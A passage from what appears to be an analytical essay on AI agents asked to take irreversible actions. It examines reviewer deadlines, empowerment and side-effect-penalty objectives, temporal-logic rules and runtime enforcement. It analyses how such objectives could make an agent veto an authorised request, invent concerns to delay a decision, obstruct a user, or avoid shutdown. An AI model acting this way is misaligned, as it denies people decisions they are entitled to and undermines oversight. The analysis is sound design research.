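The result is less impressive for the cases that the court should have rejected outright. Unassisted students rejected eight of the eleven (73%) and assisted students rejected nine (82%). Both groups had a checklist, training and ten minutes per case. A validity review becomes a formality when reviewers don't have time to do it properly, with or without an AI. The Los Angeles court that supplied the cases has about four minutes for each. It rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented judgment.

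Radiologists reading mammograms resisted wrong advice far less well than the law students did, in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Source-Dependent Deference* also summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. One likely reason is that a radiologist can't check the suggestion against a cited page, as a law student can check a date.

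Outside such experiments, the rates are hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. The judges might have decided the same way without the tool, and some of the participants may already have agreed with the advice. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the harm, because the researchers knew which of the AI agents' actions were wrong. When prompted for permission, participants in one condition approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). This analysis was exploratory. An independent reviewer might do better, since these participants were answering prompts during a task.

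The usual remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises. For the archive, the reviewer would read the order and the file list, answer each question on the form, and only then see the agent's recommendation. If the reviewer disagreed with it, they would explain which record settles the matter. This would probably save less time than Worledge and colleagues measured, because their students saw the recommendation from the start, but the extra minutes are worth spending on a rare, irreversible action. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, adds that human review is weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

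### When the reviewer does not answer

If a reviewer is ill, overloaded or ignores the request, the agent must not treat the silence as approval. *Authorization you build* makes this an explicit rule for unattended agents. But if the request stays pending indefinitely, the reviewer's absence has the same effect as a veto. Every referral therefore needs a deadline and a substitute who takes over automatically when the deadline passes. With a two-day delay on the archive, the reviewer could have the first day and the substitute the second, so the review would not lengthen the manager's wait.

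Assisted-dying systems have had to deal with doctors who won't take part. In Western Australia, doctors turned down 422 of 1,329 first requests in 2024–25. The most common reason was that the doctor was not eligible to take on the role, and 35 refusals were for conscientious objection. The refusals were unrelated to whether the patient qualified. A doctor who refuses must give the patient the contact details of a service that helps find someone else. In New Zealand, a doctor who conscientiously objects must tell the patient so and mention the right to ask for a replacement.

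These duties work only if the doctor responds. In Victoria, Australia, the Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025) still receives reports of practitioners ignoring or obstructing patients' requests. Software has an advantage here because it can start a timer when the request goes out and act when the timer expires, without relying on the person who hasn't responded to admit it.

The substitute also has to be available. In May 2026 New Zealand's lists contained 121 practitioners but only three psychiatrists, and two of the four regions had no psychiatrist, although practitioners can travel or hold consultations by video. If two reviewers are each away 10% of the time and their absences are independent, both are away 1% of the time. Two colleagues in the same office take the same public holidays, so the substitute should work somewhere else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*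 (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting, which lets a company add reviewers before a backlog forms.

If the substitute also fails to answer, the request should go to a duty officer whose job includes deciding it in time. The UT Austin lecture allows for an emergency route with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. Until somebody decides, the agent should report the request as undecided and name the person who has it. The company can usually afford to store an archive for another day while it waits for a decision.

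The patient can't spare the time so easily. Her message doesn't need to be reviewed before it goes out, because the doctors who receive it establish whether her decision is valid. If her consultant hasn't replied by the deadline, the assistant should send the message to the doctor on duty and tell the patient.

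## How empowerment and option-value objectives treat an irreversible choice

An agent can hold up a decision indefinitely if it does better by its own objective while the decision waits, just as a reviewer can by never answering. Software outside the model can enforce confirmation steps, delays and reviews whatever the model's objective is. Some researchers try to build respect for people into the objective itself, by training assistants to maximise human empowerment. Empowerment and a right to decide both concern a person's control over what happens, but they conflict when the person makes a choice that ends her other choices.

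### Measuring influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the link between what someone does and what she later senses as a communication channel. Her action *A* is the message sent, and the later sensation *S* is the message received. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the average number of bits that *S* reveals about *A*, and it depends on how often she takes each action. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce:

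empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all probability distributions for *A*

Someone with a working light switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, because she can bring about two outcomes that she can tell apart. A second switch that does the same thing adds nothing, and if her only switch is broken, she has 0 bits. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events she can produce, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

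Empowerment is a capacity, so it measures what a person could do rather than what she will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the pattern of actions that achieves this capacity differs from the way an empowerment-driven agent behaves. A person can therefore score high because of an option she never uses.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general drive that might help living things survive, in place of specific ones such as a bacterium's need for sugar. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes the same quantity as the options "available and visible to the organism". Death gets the lowest possible score because empowerment is zero when an organism has no control over what it senses.

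### Assistants that maximise it

An assistant can aim to increase the user's empowerment instead of its own. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this by having people share control of a simulated lunar lander with a software co-pilot. They approximated empowerment by simulating ten random trajectories from each state and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied.

A person can have many options now and few later, so an assistant also has to look ahead. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add up the influence of the user's actions over time:

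total = *E*₀ + *γE*₁ + *γ*²*E*₂ + …

Here *Eₜ* is the number of bits at step *t*, and the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. Myers and colleagues use "effective empowerment", the mutual information produced by what people actually do, because it is easier to estimate than capacity. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) train assistants in grid worlds on the same kind of sum.

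*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models, training coding assistants with a method called Empower. When a programmer writes routine code, the next lines are easy to predict, so typing them gives her little influence over how the program turns out. Empower uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is, and trains the assistant on the longest one whose likelihood stays above a set threshold. The assistant learns to fill in the obvious part and stop where the programmer is likely to have a decision to make.

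In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. But in tests with a simulated programmer, Empower outperformed assistants that Ellis and colleagues had trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

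All of this work was in competitive programming, where a bad suggestion wastes a few keystrokes. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that infer when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. Predictability is a poor test of whether an agent should take an irreversible action. A manager may clear out old folders every Friday, but she hasn't authorised this Friday's deletion, and she might have kept one of the folders.

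Empower sets *γ* to 0, so its agent does not maximise a long-run total and has no particular reason to veto anything. An agent that looks ahead can have such a reason.

### A choice that ends all the others

Suppose a person can choose at each step among four reversible options and a fifth that permanently ends all her choices. The patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment is in roughly this position. Suppose also that the fifth option works only if her assistant cooperates, and that each option has a different, certain result.

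| Her situation | Empowerment per step |
|---|---|
| All five options work | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| The assistant blocks the fifth | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| She has used the fifth | 0 bits |

Let the discount factor *γ* be 0.9. If she asks for the fifth option and the assistant refuses now and in future, she keeps four options at every later step, for a total of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. If the assistant obeys, the total is 0. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore refuses. A different *γ* would change the 20 but not the decision, as long as future steps have some weight.

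The objective does penalize the veto. If all five options stayed open and she never used the fifth, the total would be 2.32/(1 − 0.9) = 23.2 bits, so blocking it loses 3.2 bits. But the assistant would lose much more, 20 bits, by doing what she asks.

The comparison is closer if the assistant sets its policy before she has asked. Let *p* be the chance that she uses the fifth option at any given step. She has 2.32 bits now, and with probability 1 − *p* she faces the same situation at the next step, so the value of honouring the option is

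*V* = 2.32 + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = 2.32/(1 − 0.9(1 − *p*))

| Chance of use per step | Value of honouring the option | Value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2 bits | 20 bits |
| 1% | 21.3 bits | 20 bits |
| 1.8% | 20.0 bits | 20 bits |
| 5% | 16.0 bits | 20 bits |

The assistant would honour the option only for someone who had less than about a 1.8% chance of using it at each step. In general the limit is 0.161(1 − *γ*)/*γ*, so it falls as the assistant gives more weight to the future, from about 16% when *γ* is 0.5 to about 0.16% when *γ* is 0.99.

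Even below the limit, she could not rely on the policy, because once she asks, the assistant again compares 20 bits with 0 and does better by breaking its promise. For the fifth option to be open to her, the assistant would need a binding commitment, meaning a restriction on its own later behaviour that it cannot revoke.

Effective empowerment makes things worse, because an option that people rarely use adds almost no information about what they do. Suppose the person takes the fifth option 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other four. Her five options score 2.06 bits per step instead of 2.32, and honouring the fifth is worth 18.9 bits in total, less than blocking it. The break-even chance of use falls from 1.8% per step to roughly one in 390,000. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a related oddity in which someone's actions generate no further information of this kind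 if we know her goal and she pursues it without any randomness. A patient who has firmly made up her mind could therefore score lower than one who is still wavering.

The best theoretical defence of these assistants concerns average reward. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a *γ* close enough to 1, maximising effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward. They assume that the human's possible aims are spread evenly over all states and that she can reach any state given enough time. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rely on a similar result, that keeping options open helps with most possible goals. Their assistant maximises the number of states another agent can reach, and they note that this includes self-preservation, meaning that it avoids states nobody can leave.

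Averaging over possible aims is sensible when the assistant doesn't know what someone wants, and it gives the assistant a good reason not to delete a database that nobody asked it to delete. But the patient has said what she wants, so it doesn't help her that the veto would have suited most of the aims she might have had. The guarantee also requires a *γ* near 1, where the assistant is least likely to honour the fifth option.

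These figures apply to an agent that maximises the long-run total. A language model trained on an approximation of that total may behave differently. The five-option example is a calculation of what the objective rewards, not an experiment.

### How many options does an archive hold?

Deleting an archive leaves the company with many other options, so the loss is finite, but its size depends on how the designer describes the situation. If the designer treats the archive as a single object that the company can keep or delete, the manager's order to delete it removes one bit of choice. If the designer treats each of the 48,210 files as a separate choice, there are 2^48,210 possible combinations, and the same order removes 48,210 bits.

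Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) make a similar complaint in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, calling empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain the problem in terms of goals. People care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, but capacity counts different positions of the specks as different outcomes if someone can move them.

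The designer also has to decide whose options count. In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Likewise, an agent that keeps the archive to preserve the manager's options may be keeping personal data that former customers want deleted.

### Why authorisation does not help

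Suppose the patient confirms her decision, waits, and convinces an independent reviewer that the choice is informed and her own. The total is still 0 if the assistant obeys and 20 if it refuses. The sum doesn't depend on how she reached her decision, so completing the procedure gives the assistant no reason to obey.

The procedure itself earns bits, however. While it runs, she still has her four other options, worth 2 bits per step. If the assistant has to obey at the end, its total depends on how long it can make the procedure last:

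| Steps before the assistant obeys | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2.0 bits |
| 5 | 8.2 bits |
| 10 | 13.0 bits |
| 20 | 17.6 bits |
| Never | 20 bits |

Each additional question or reviewer adds to the total. An agent with this objective would have a reason to find her answers unclear, report a new concern or restart the deliberation period, all of which look like diligence. A fixed end date that the agent can't change prevents these delays, but the agent would still have a reason to delay and may look for other ways to do so.

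An agent that maximises a person's empowerment could also do so by adding options she doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a robot serving a human who has one of four goals. The robot can either unlock the goals or block them and activate seven switches that affect nothing the human cares about. Over three steps, the switches offer 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7, so a robot that maximises empowerment activates the switches, and the human can't achieve her goal. A control panel with dozens of preferences but no working delete button has the same flaw.

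A designer could add a reward for carrying out authorised requests and make it large enough to outweigh the lost bits of empowerment. Only that reward would then make the agent comply, and it would have to be larger for a patient with more options to lose. It is simpler to take the decision out of the objective and write it as a rule.

### Penalising side effects

Another family of methods gives the agent an ordinary task and subtracts a penalty for closing off possibilities along the way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use a reward of the form

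task reward − *β* × deviation from a baseline

where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent could get from one state of the world to another. It then takes the average drop in this figure over all states, compared with the baseline. If the agent breaks a vase, every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable, so the penalty is large. Moving the vase to another table costs little.

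Whether the penalty also covers what *people* do depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Eating the sushi is irreversible. When the baseline was the starting state, in which the sushi was uneaten, the agent vetoed the customer's choice by removing the dish to stop them from eating it.

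When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. The agent also didn't interfere under a third version, the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues write that maximising empowerment would encourage the same interference, and that they don't know how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids it.

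The better baselines therefore protect a person when she acts without the agent, but not when she acts through it. Carrying out the manager's order destroys an archive that would survive if the agent did nothing, so the penalty counts the loss as the agent's effect. If the company's systems have 100 possible states and 40 of them include the archive, deleting it lowers average reachability by 0.4. With *β* at 10, the penalty is 4, so the agent obeys if the reward for following the order is 5 and refuses if it is 3. Krakovna and colleagues want this trade-off so that an agent will break eggs for an omelette but not a vase for a shortcut. But it also makes the agent's obedience to the manager depend on the size of the reward. Average reachability can't fall by more than 1, so the penalty never exceeds *β*, and the agent obeys any order whose reward is above 10. It refuses an order with a smaller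 reward if enough of the possible states include the archive.

The patient's message is a harder case. To catch delayed effects, the stepwise method compares the future after an action with the future in which the agent does nothing. Her doctors may stop the treatment if the assistant sends her message, but will continue it otherwise. The penalty for sending the message therefore includes everything her doctors then do at her request.

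Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

task reward − *λ* × (total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing) / (total it could achieve by doing nothing)

In the grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent noticeably more careful. The method measures what the agent could do later, not what the person could, so a patient's death matters only if it changes the agent's options. When *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished its task if finishing ended the episode. Because it could achieve nothing afterwards, the penalty was the full *λ*, which exceeded the reward of 1 for finishing. Whether the agent obeys an instruction to take such a final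 action therefore depends entirely on the *λ* that the designer chose in advance.

The two methods also differ when an agent prevents an irreversible outcome. Relative reachability, in its standard form, penalises only decreases. Suppose the storage system is due to delete the archive at noon and the agent cancels the deletion. Someone can still delete the archive later, so hardly any state becomes unreachable, and the penalty does almost nothing to discourage the agent from overruling the manager. Attainable utility preservation penalises increases too. Turner and colleagues chose this to penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown, which improves its own prospects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method, adds that penalising increases helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that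 it also makes the agent more reluctant to make changes that people want.

| Objective | Person acts without the agent | Person orders the agent to act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the person's empowerment | Agent gains by preventing it | Agent refuses |
| Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | Agent gains by preventing it | Agent obeys if the task reward exceeds the penalty |
| Relative reachability, inaction baselines | Agent leaves it alone | Agent obeys if the task reward exceeds the penalty |
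| Attainable utility preservation | Agent leaves it alone | As above, but the penalty tracks the agent's own prospects |

The first row assumes that the person's act ends most of her options. The experiments behind the other rows exposed bad incentives in tiny simulated worlds, but they can't show how often a deployed agent would act on those incentives.

### Waiting for information

Economists give a narrower reason for valuing open options. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, considered projects that nobody can undo, such as developing a natural area. If more information may arrive before a later decision, a simple comparison of expected benefits overstates the value of the irreversible project, because it leaves out the extra value of waiting and using that information.

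Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise, and each period of waiting reduces the value of the result by 5%.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Learn the result first, then act only if it is good | 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 | 6.65 |
| Wait one period without learning anything, then act | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |

Waiting is worth far more than acting now if it brings new information, and less if it doesn't. If the news is good, the economist acts and collects the payoff of 10, even though this closes off every alternative. An agent that maximises empowerment would refuse even then, because acting would still close off those alternatives.

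This supports a finite delay. If the information is certain to arrive on a known date, waiting up to 37 periods for it is better than acting now. Beyond that, discounting outweighs the gain. The test is more permissive when the date is uncertain. On these figures, waiting another period is worthwhile whenever there is at least a 0.9% chance that the information will arrive in that period. An agent could nearly always claim a 1% chance that useful information will arrive, which is another reason to tie a delay to a named piece of information and a date.

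Somebody also has to supply the 10 and the 20. If the loss is 40 instead of 20, acting now is worth −5, and without further information the best choice under the model is never to act. Whoever sets the size of the loss can therefore decide the outcome while seeming only to calculate it. As with the cost test for adding a step, a company can estimate these figures for its archive, but only the patient can supply them for her own treatment. Her assistant can tell her that a test result is due on Thursday, but she decides whether it is worth waiting for.

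### When an extra option does harm

Empowerment and the economists' option value both assume that an extra option can't leave a person worse off, because she can always ignore it. The philosopher J. David Velleman denies this in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but the invitation takes away the outcome she had before, which was to be absent without choosing to be.

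Velleman argues that a recognised option of euthanasia does the same to a patient. Staying alive becomes her choice instead of the default, so other people can expect her to justify it. If her family is exhausted and her care is expensive, she may find this hard and reasonably conclude that she ought to die, although she would have been better off if the question had never come up. Velleman doesn't assume that she is confused or that anyone has threatened her, so a reviewer could find her decision valid. He presents this as one consideration against establishing such a right, without weighing it against those in favour.

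If he is correct, a score of 2.32 bits isn't always better for someone than a score of 2, and an assistant that keeps adding options may harm the person it serves. The argument might also seem to support a veto, since it implies that some people are better off without the fifth option.

But the harm Velleman describes comes from *offering* the option, so a veto at the moment of request comes too late to prevent it. The patient on a ventilator already has a legal right to refuse treatment, and her relatives know it. If her assistant blocks her message, she still has to justify staying alive, and has also lost the ability to decide. Some people would prefer never to have had the choice. The assistant cannot restore that situation, but it can avoid making matters worse. It should never bring up ending treatment unasked or list it among her daily options. If she withdraws a request, it should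 not tell her relatives or remind her later that she can repeat it.

Removing an option in advance can protect the archive. Velleman mentions a night cashier who is safer because he can't open the safe. Similarly, nobody gains much by threatening or flattering a manager who can't delete the archive without a second person's approval. She or her company can choose that restriction beforehand, knowing what they give up, rather than discover it when the agent declines to act.

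## Writing the right to decide as a rule

An agent that values open options gains nothing by carrying out an authorised decision that closes them. A designer who wants the agent to carry it out must add separate rules for which events must happen, in what order and by when. The agent can follow these rules without scoring the result, as long as it has a reliable record of how far each request has progressed.

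### The stages of a request

Software outside the model can track every request for an irreversible action through the same stages. In the archive case, the manager gives her order at 10:14 on a Tuesday. In the medical case, the patient asks her assistant one evening to tell her doctors that she wants to stop treatment.

| Stage | Archive | Patient's message |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Tuesday 10:14, manager orders the deletion | 20:30, patient asks for the message |
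| Informed | 10:15, her phone shows the storage system's records | 20:31, a screen shows the exact text and recipients |
| Confirmed | 10:19, she types the archive's name | 20:34, she approves the wording |
| Waited | Thursday 10:14, two working days after the order | 20:36, two minutes after she approves |
| Reviewed | Wednesday 15:00, reviewer confirms her authority | Not needed, because the doctors check the decision |
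| Authorised | Thursday 10:14 | 20:36 |
| Executed | Thursday 10:15, storage system deletes the files | 20:36, messaging system sends the text |

The wait and the review overlap. A request can also end if the person withdraws it or a human rejects it for a stated reason. The agent cannot mark any stage complete. The manager's confirmation comes from her phone, a timer ends the wait, and the reviewer signs the form.

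### Three rules

The tracking software then applies three rules:

- **Authorisation rule:** the system never executes a request without authorisation.
- **Execution rule:** once a request has authorisation, it ends in execution or withdrawal within a fixed time.
- **Answer rule:** every request reaches authorisation, withdrawal or a reasoned rejection by a human within a fixed time.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. In it, G means "at every moment", F≤*t* means "at some moment within the next *t*", the arrow means "if … then", and ∨ means "or". For any one request, the rules become

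G (execute → authorised)

G (authorised → F≤*a* (execute ∨ withdraw))

G (request → F≤*b* (authorised ∨ withdraw ∨ reject))

For the archive, *a* might be an hour and *b* three working days, which leaves a day to spare if the reviewer and the substitute are both late.

The authorisation rule only forbids unauthorised actions, so an agent that never acts satisfies it. The other two rules each exclude a different way of doing nothing.

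| Agent | Authorisation rule | Execution rule | Answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every request | Kept | Kept, because nothing is ever authorised | Broken |
| Completes the procedure, then stalls | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Obeys at once | Broken | Kept, because nothing is ever authorised | Broken |

With all three rules in place, the manager has a claim on the system. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) uses Feinberg's distinction between negative rights, which require others not to do something, and positive rights, which require others to do something. One of its examples of a positive right is a creditor's right to demand repayment at any time after an agreed period. If he demands it, the debtor has to pay. The manager is in a similar position once she has waited her two days.

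The rules depend on how precisely their terms are defined. If an agent could record a withdrawal because the manager "seemed to have doubts", it could end any request that way, so a withdrawal counts only if it comes from her. A rejection counts only if a human names the step that failed or one of the narrow grounds for refusal fixed in advance. The manager's silence can count as a withdrawal if she hasn't answered the confirmation prompt by the deadline, but only if the prompt reached her and she was able to answer. Otherwise an agent could defeat a request by failing to deliver the prompt. A reviewer's silence never counts as a withdrawal.

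### What software can enforce

In runtime enforcement, one program watches another and corrects it as it runs. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that an enforcer that can only shut a system down is limited to safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. The authorisation rule is a safety property. An enforcer that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce some liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens.

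The execution rule has a deadline, so the software can detect exactly when the agent has broken it. But shutting the agent down at that moment doesn't delete the archive, so the software must be able to insert the deletion itself. A filter on the model's output isn't enough for this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies rules about order while the model is writing a command, so that the command complies. This would suit the authorisation rule. But in the paper's basic model of an agent, a session ends as soon as the model produces text for the user without a command, so a model could write a closing message and leave the authorised deletion undone.

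*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) studies enforcers that control some actions but not others. An enforcer that can't suppress an action can't enforce a ban on it, so the agent must not hold its own key to the storage system. Software alone can't enforce the answer rule, because it can insert a reminder or a referral to a substitute but not a reviewer's judgment. The company can keep that rule only by employing enough reviewers.

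An enforcer could also block or change events that the rules allow. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) therefore requires "transparency", meaning that an enforcer must pass on unchanged any event that keeps the record within the rules. Under this condition, if the deletion satisfies the rules, a procedural agent's checking software must let it through, whatever the outcome.

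### When the person changes her mind

Suppose the legal department tells the manager on Wednesday afternoon that it needs the archive for a tax inquiry. She withdraws the order from her phone, which ends the request, and the storage system puts the files back online. The inquiry closes the following Monday, and she orders the deletion again. This is a new request, with a new prompt and a new two-day wait, because the contents of the archive or the people using it may have changed. The reviewer can rely on the same document as evidence of her authority. Her earlier withdrawal should not make the new wait longer, since the wait exists to let people withdraw and a penalty would discourage them from doing so.

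If she changes her mind at 10:20 on Thursday, after the deletion, the rules can't help her.

The patient can change her mind for longer. If she takes back her approval at 20:35, the messaging system sends nothing. If she does so the next morning, her doctors have the message but may still be checking her decision, and the treatment continues. She asks the assistant to tell them to disregard the message. The assistant should send this second message as soon as she approves it, because a delay could let the doctors stop treatment she now wants. If she decides again that evening to stop treatment, the assistant sends a third message under the same rules as the first. Her doctors may reasonably ask whether the decision is settled, but the assistant should not decide that for them by withholding the third message.

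### Whether an objective could do the same

The empowerment totals did not measure whether a result was authorised, because they counted only what remained possible afterwards. A designer could try to fix this by making the objective also depend on how the result came about.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives the economic case for this. People's preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He calls the end result alone a *culmination outcome*, and the result together with the process a *comprehensive outcome*. Deleting the archive without asking and deleting it with authorisation have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. Sen also points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. An assistant that is still working out at 20:36 whether the patient's message is a good idea has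 not avoided the choice, because sending nothing keeps her on the ventilator.

In machine learning, a reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action. If the description of the situation lists only the files on a disk, both deletions earn the same reward. Adding the request's stage to the description allows their rewards to differ. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines "modal" tasks, which judge an agent partly by what it *could have done*, and proves that a single Markovian reward typically can't express them. The right to decide also depends partly on what could have happened. If the withdrawal button was broken for those two days, the manager's wait was invalid even if she never tried to press it. A designer can record whether the button worked, but has to think of every such condition beforehand.

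Philosophers ask a more general version of this question. To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to restate it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, using a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 description of the method. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, we give the broken promise a "lexically prior" weight, so that no amount of any other good can make up for it. The restated theory may still differ from the original on *why* an act is wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lying is wrong under one theory because God forbids it, and under its consequentialized counterpart because the outcome in which someone lies ranks lower.

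Dreier later claimed that every plausible moral view has a counterpart of this kind. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Portmore and Peterson as agreeing with him and Brown as disagreeing. Brown defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, on one complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions, and that familiar theories violate each of them.

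A shared ranking of outcomes can reproduce a rule only if the same options are right whoever is choosing. Many people think that you may not kill one innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing two. That view gives each person a different aim, which is not to kill anyone *herself*, so no shared ranking can reproduce it. The right to decide works the same way. Suppose an agent could override one manager's order to stop two other agents from overriding orders. An objective that counts overridden decisions as bad outcomes favours the override, but the rules forbid it.

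A company that builds a single agent can partly avoid this problem by giving the agent a ranking of its own. Brown would say that such rankings no longer describe a single good that everyone should maximise, but the company doesn't need them to. However, an agent whose ranking counts only its own overrides would still override one decision today if that saved it from overriding two tomorrow.

Brown's next condition is that some option must always be right. Absolute rules can violate this, and the three rules above do. If a court orders the company to preserve the files, and the order comes a minute after authorisation, the execution rule still requires the deletion that the court forbids. The designer has to add an exception to that rule so that a human can still reject an authorised request on the narrow grounds. An objective would have produced an answer without this exception, though not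 necessarily a good one.

The last condition is that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second must be wrong whenever both are available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that accepts any outcome at least 80% as good as the best. An outcome worth 80 is wrong when the others are worth 100 and 120, but right when they are worth 100 and 60. The three rules don't depend on this kind of comparison, so they have no obvious conflict with the condition.

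An objective that includes history can therefore express most of the right, even without a perfect translation. The greater difficulty, which a reward for obeying authorised requests also faces, is that the other terms in a sum can outweigh a single term. A reward of 50 outweighs the 20 bits that refusing the patient preserves at a discount factor of 0.9, but not the 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 bits it preserves at 0.99.

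### Rights as permitted moves

Sen's own early account also defined rights in terms of outcomes. In it, a person has a right only if her preference is decisive between at least two social outcomes. If she prefers *x* to *y*, society must not end up with *y* when *x* is available. The two outcomes are supposed to differ only in some private matter, such as which book she reads.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that this often conflicts with what we ordinarily mean by a right. Pattanaik and Xu retell their example. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each may choose which to wear. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

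| First person | Second person |
|---|---|
| Both in white | First in white, second in blue |
| Both in blue | First in blue, second in white |
| First in white, second in blue | Both in white |
| First in blue, second in white | Both in blue |

The two people choose their shirts at the same time, without knowing each other's preferences, and each avoids the worst result they could get. Both therefore wear white. But the second person would rather have worn blue while the first wore white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in the second person's shirt. On Sen's account, society has violated the second person's right, even though nobody interfered with either choice.

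Gaertner and colleagues instead describe rights as a *game form*, which specifies the moves each player may make and their results, without mentioning preferences. In Pattanaik and Xu's version, each player has permissible and impermissible actions at each point. The manager may order, edit, confirm and withdraw. The agent may not delete the archive without authorisation or obstruct the deletion once it is authorised. On the usual view, if everyone keeps to the permissible moves, nobody has violated the manager's right, whatever happens to the files and however she later feels about it.

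The game-form account suits a procedural agent better than an account based on preferences. A planner could satisfy Sen's condition by working out which outcome the manager prefers and imposing it without asking her. An agent with a good model of her wishes could decide what happens to her archive in the same way. Under the game-form account, the agent must let her make the move herself, even if it can predict it correctly.

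Sen replied that the form of a game matters less than how society decides which moves to permit. He has a point, since a designer picks the steps for a deletion partly because they prevent bad deletions. But the designer picks them once, before anyone makes a request, and the agent doesn't reconsider that choice for each request.

Pattanaik and Xu raise a different objection, about motives. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because of the worker's religion. A list of permitted actions can't express this rule, because the same dismissal is allowed with one motive and forbidden with another. Likewise, an agent may ask the manager a question to fill a real gap in the records or to wear her down. Software can't detect the motive, but the designer can limit the opportunity, for example by allowing questions only about missing facts on a fixed list. It also helps to ask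 whether the agent would have asked the same question of someone who wanted to *keep* the archive.

### Three ways to make the rules hold

A designer can try to make the rules outrank the agent's other aims through a hard constraint, strict priority or a binding commitment.

A hard constraint removes certain actions from consideration. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models contains a short list of such constraints, including never giving serious help to someone who wants to build a weapon capable of mass casualties. They restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals to promote, so Claude must not assist an attack but need not do everything possible to prevent one. Anthropic accepts that treating these constraints as absolute will occasionally be a mistake.

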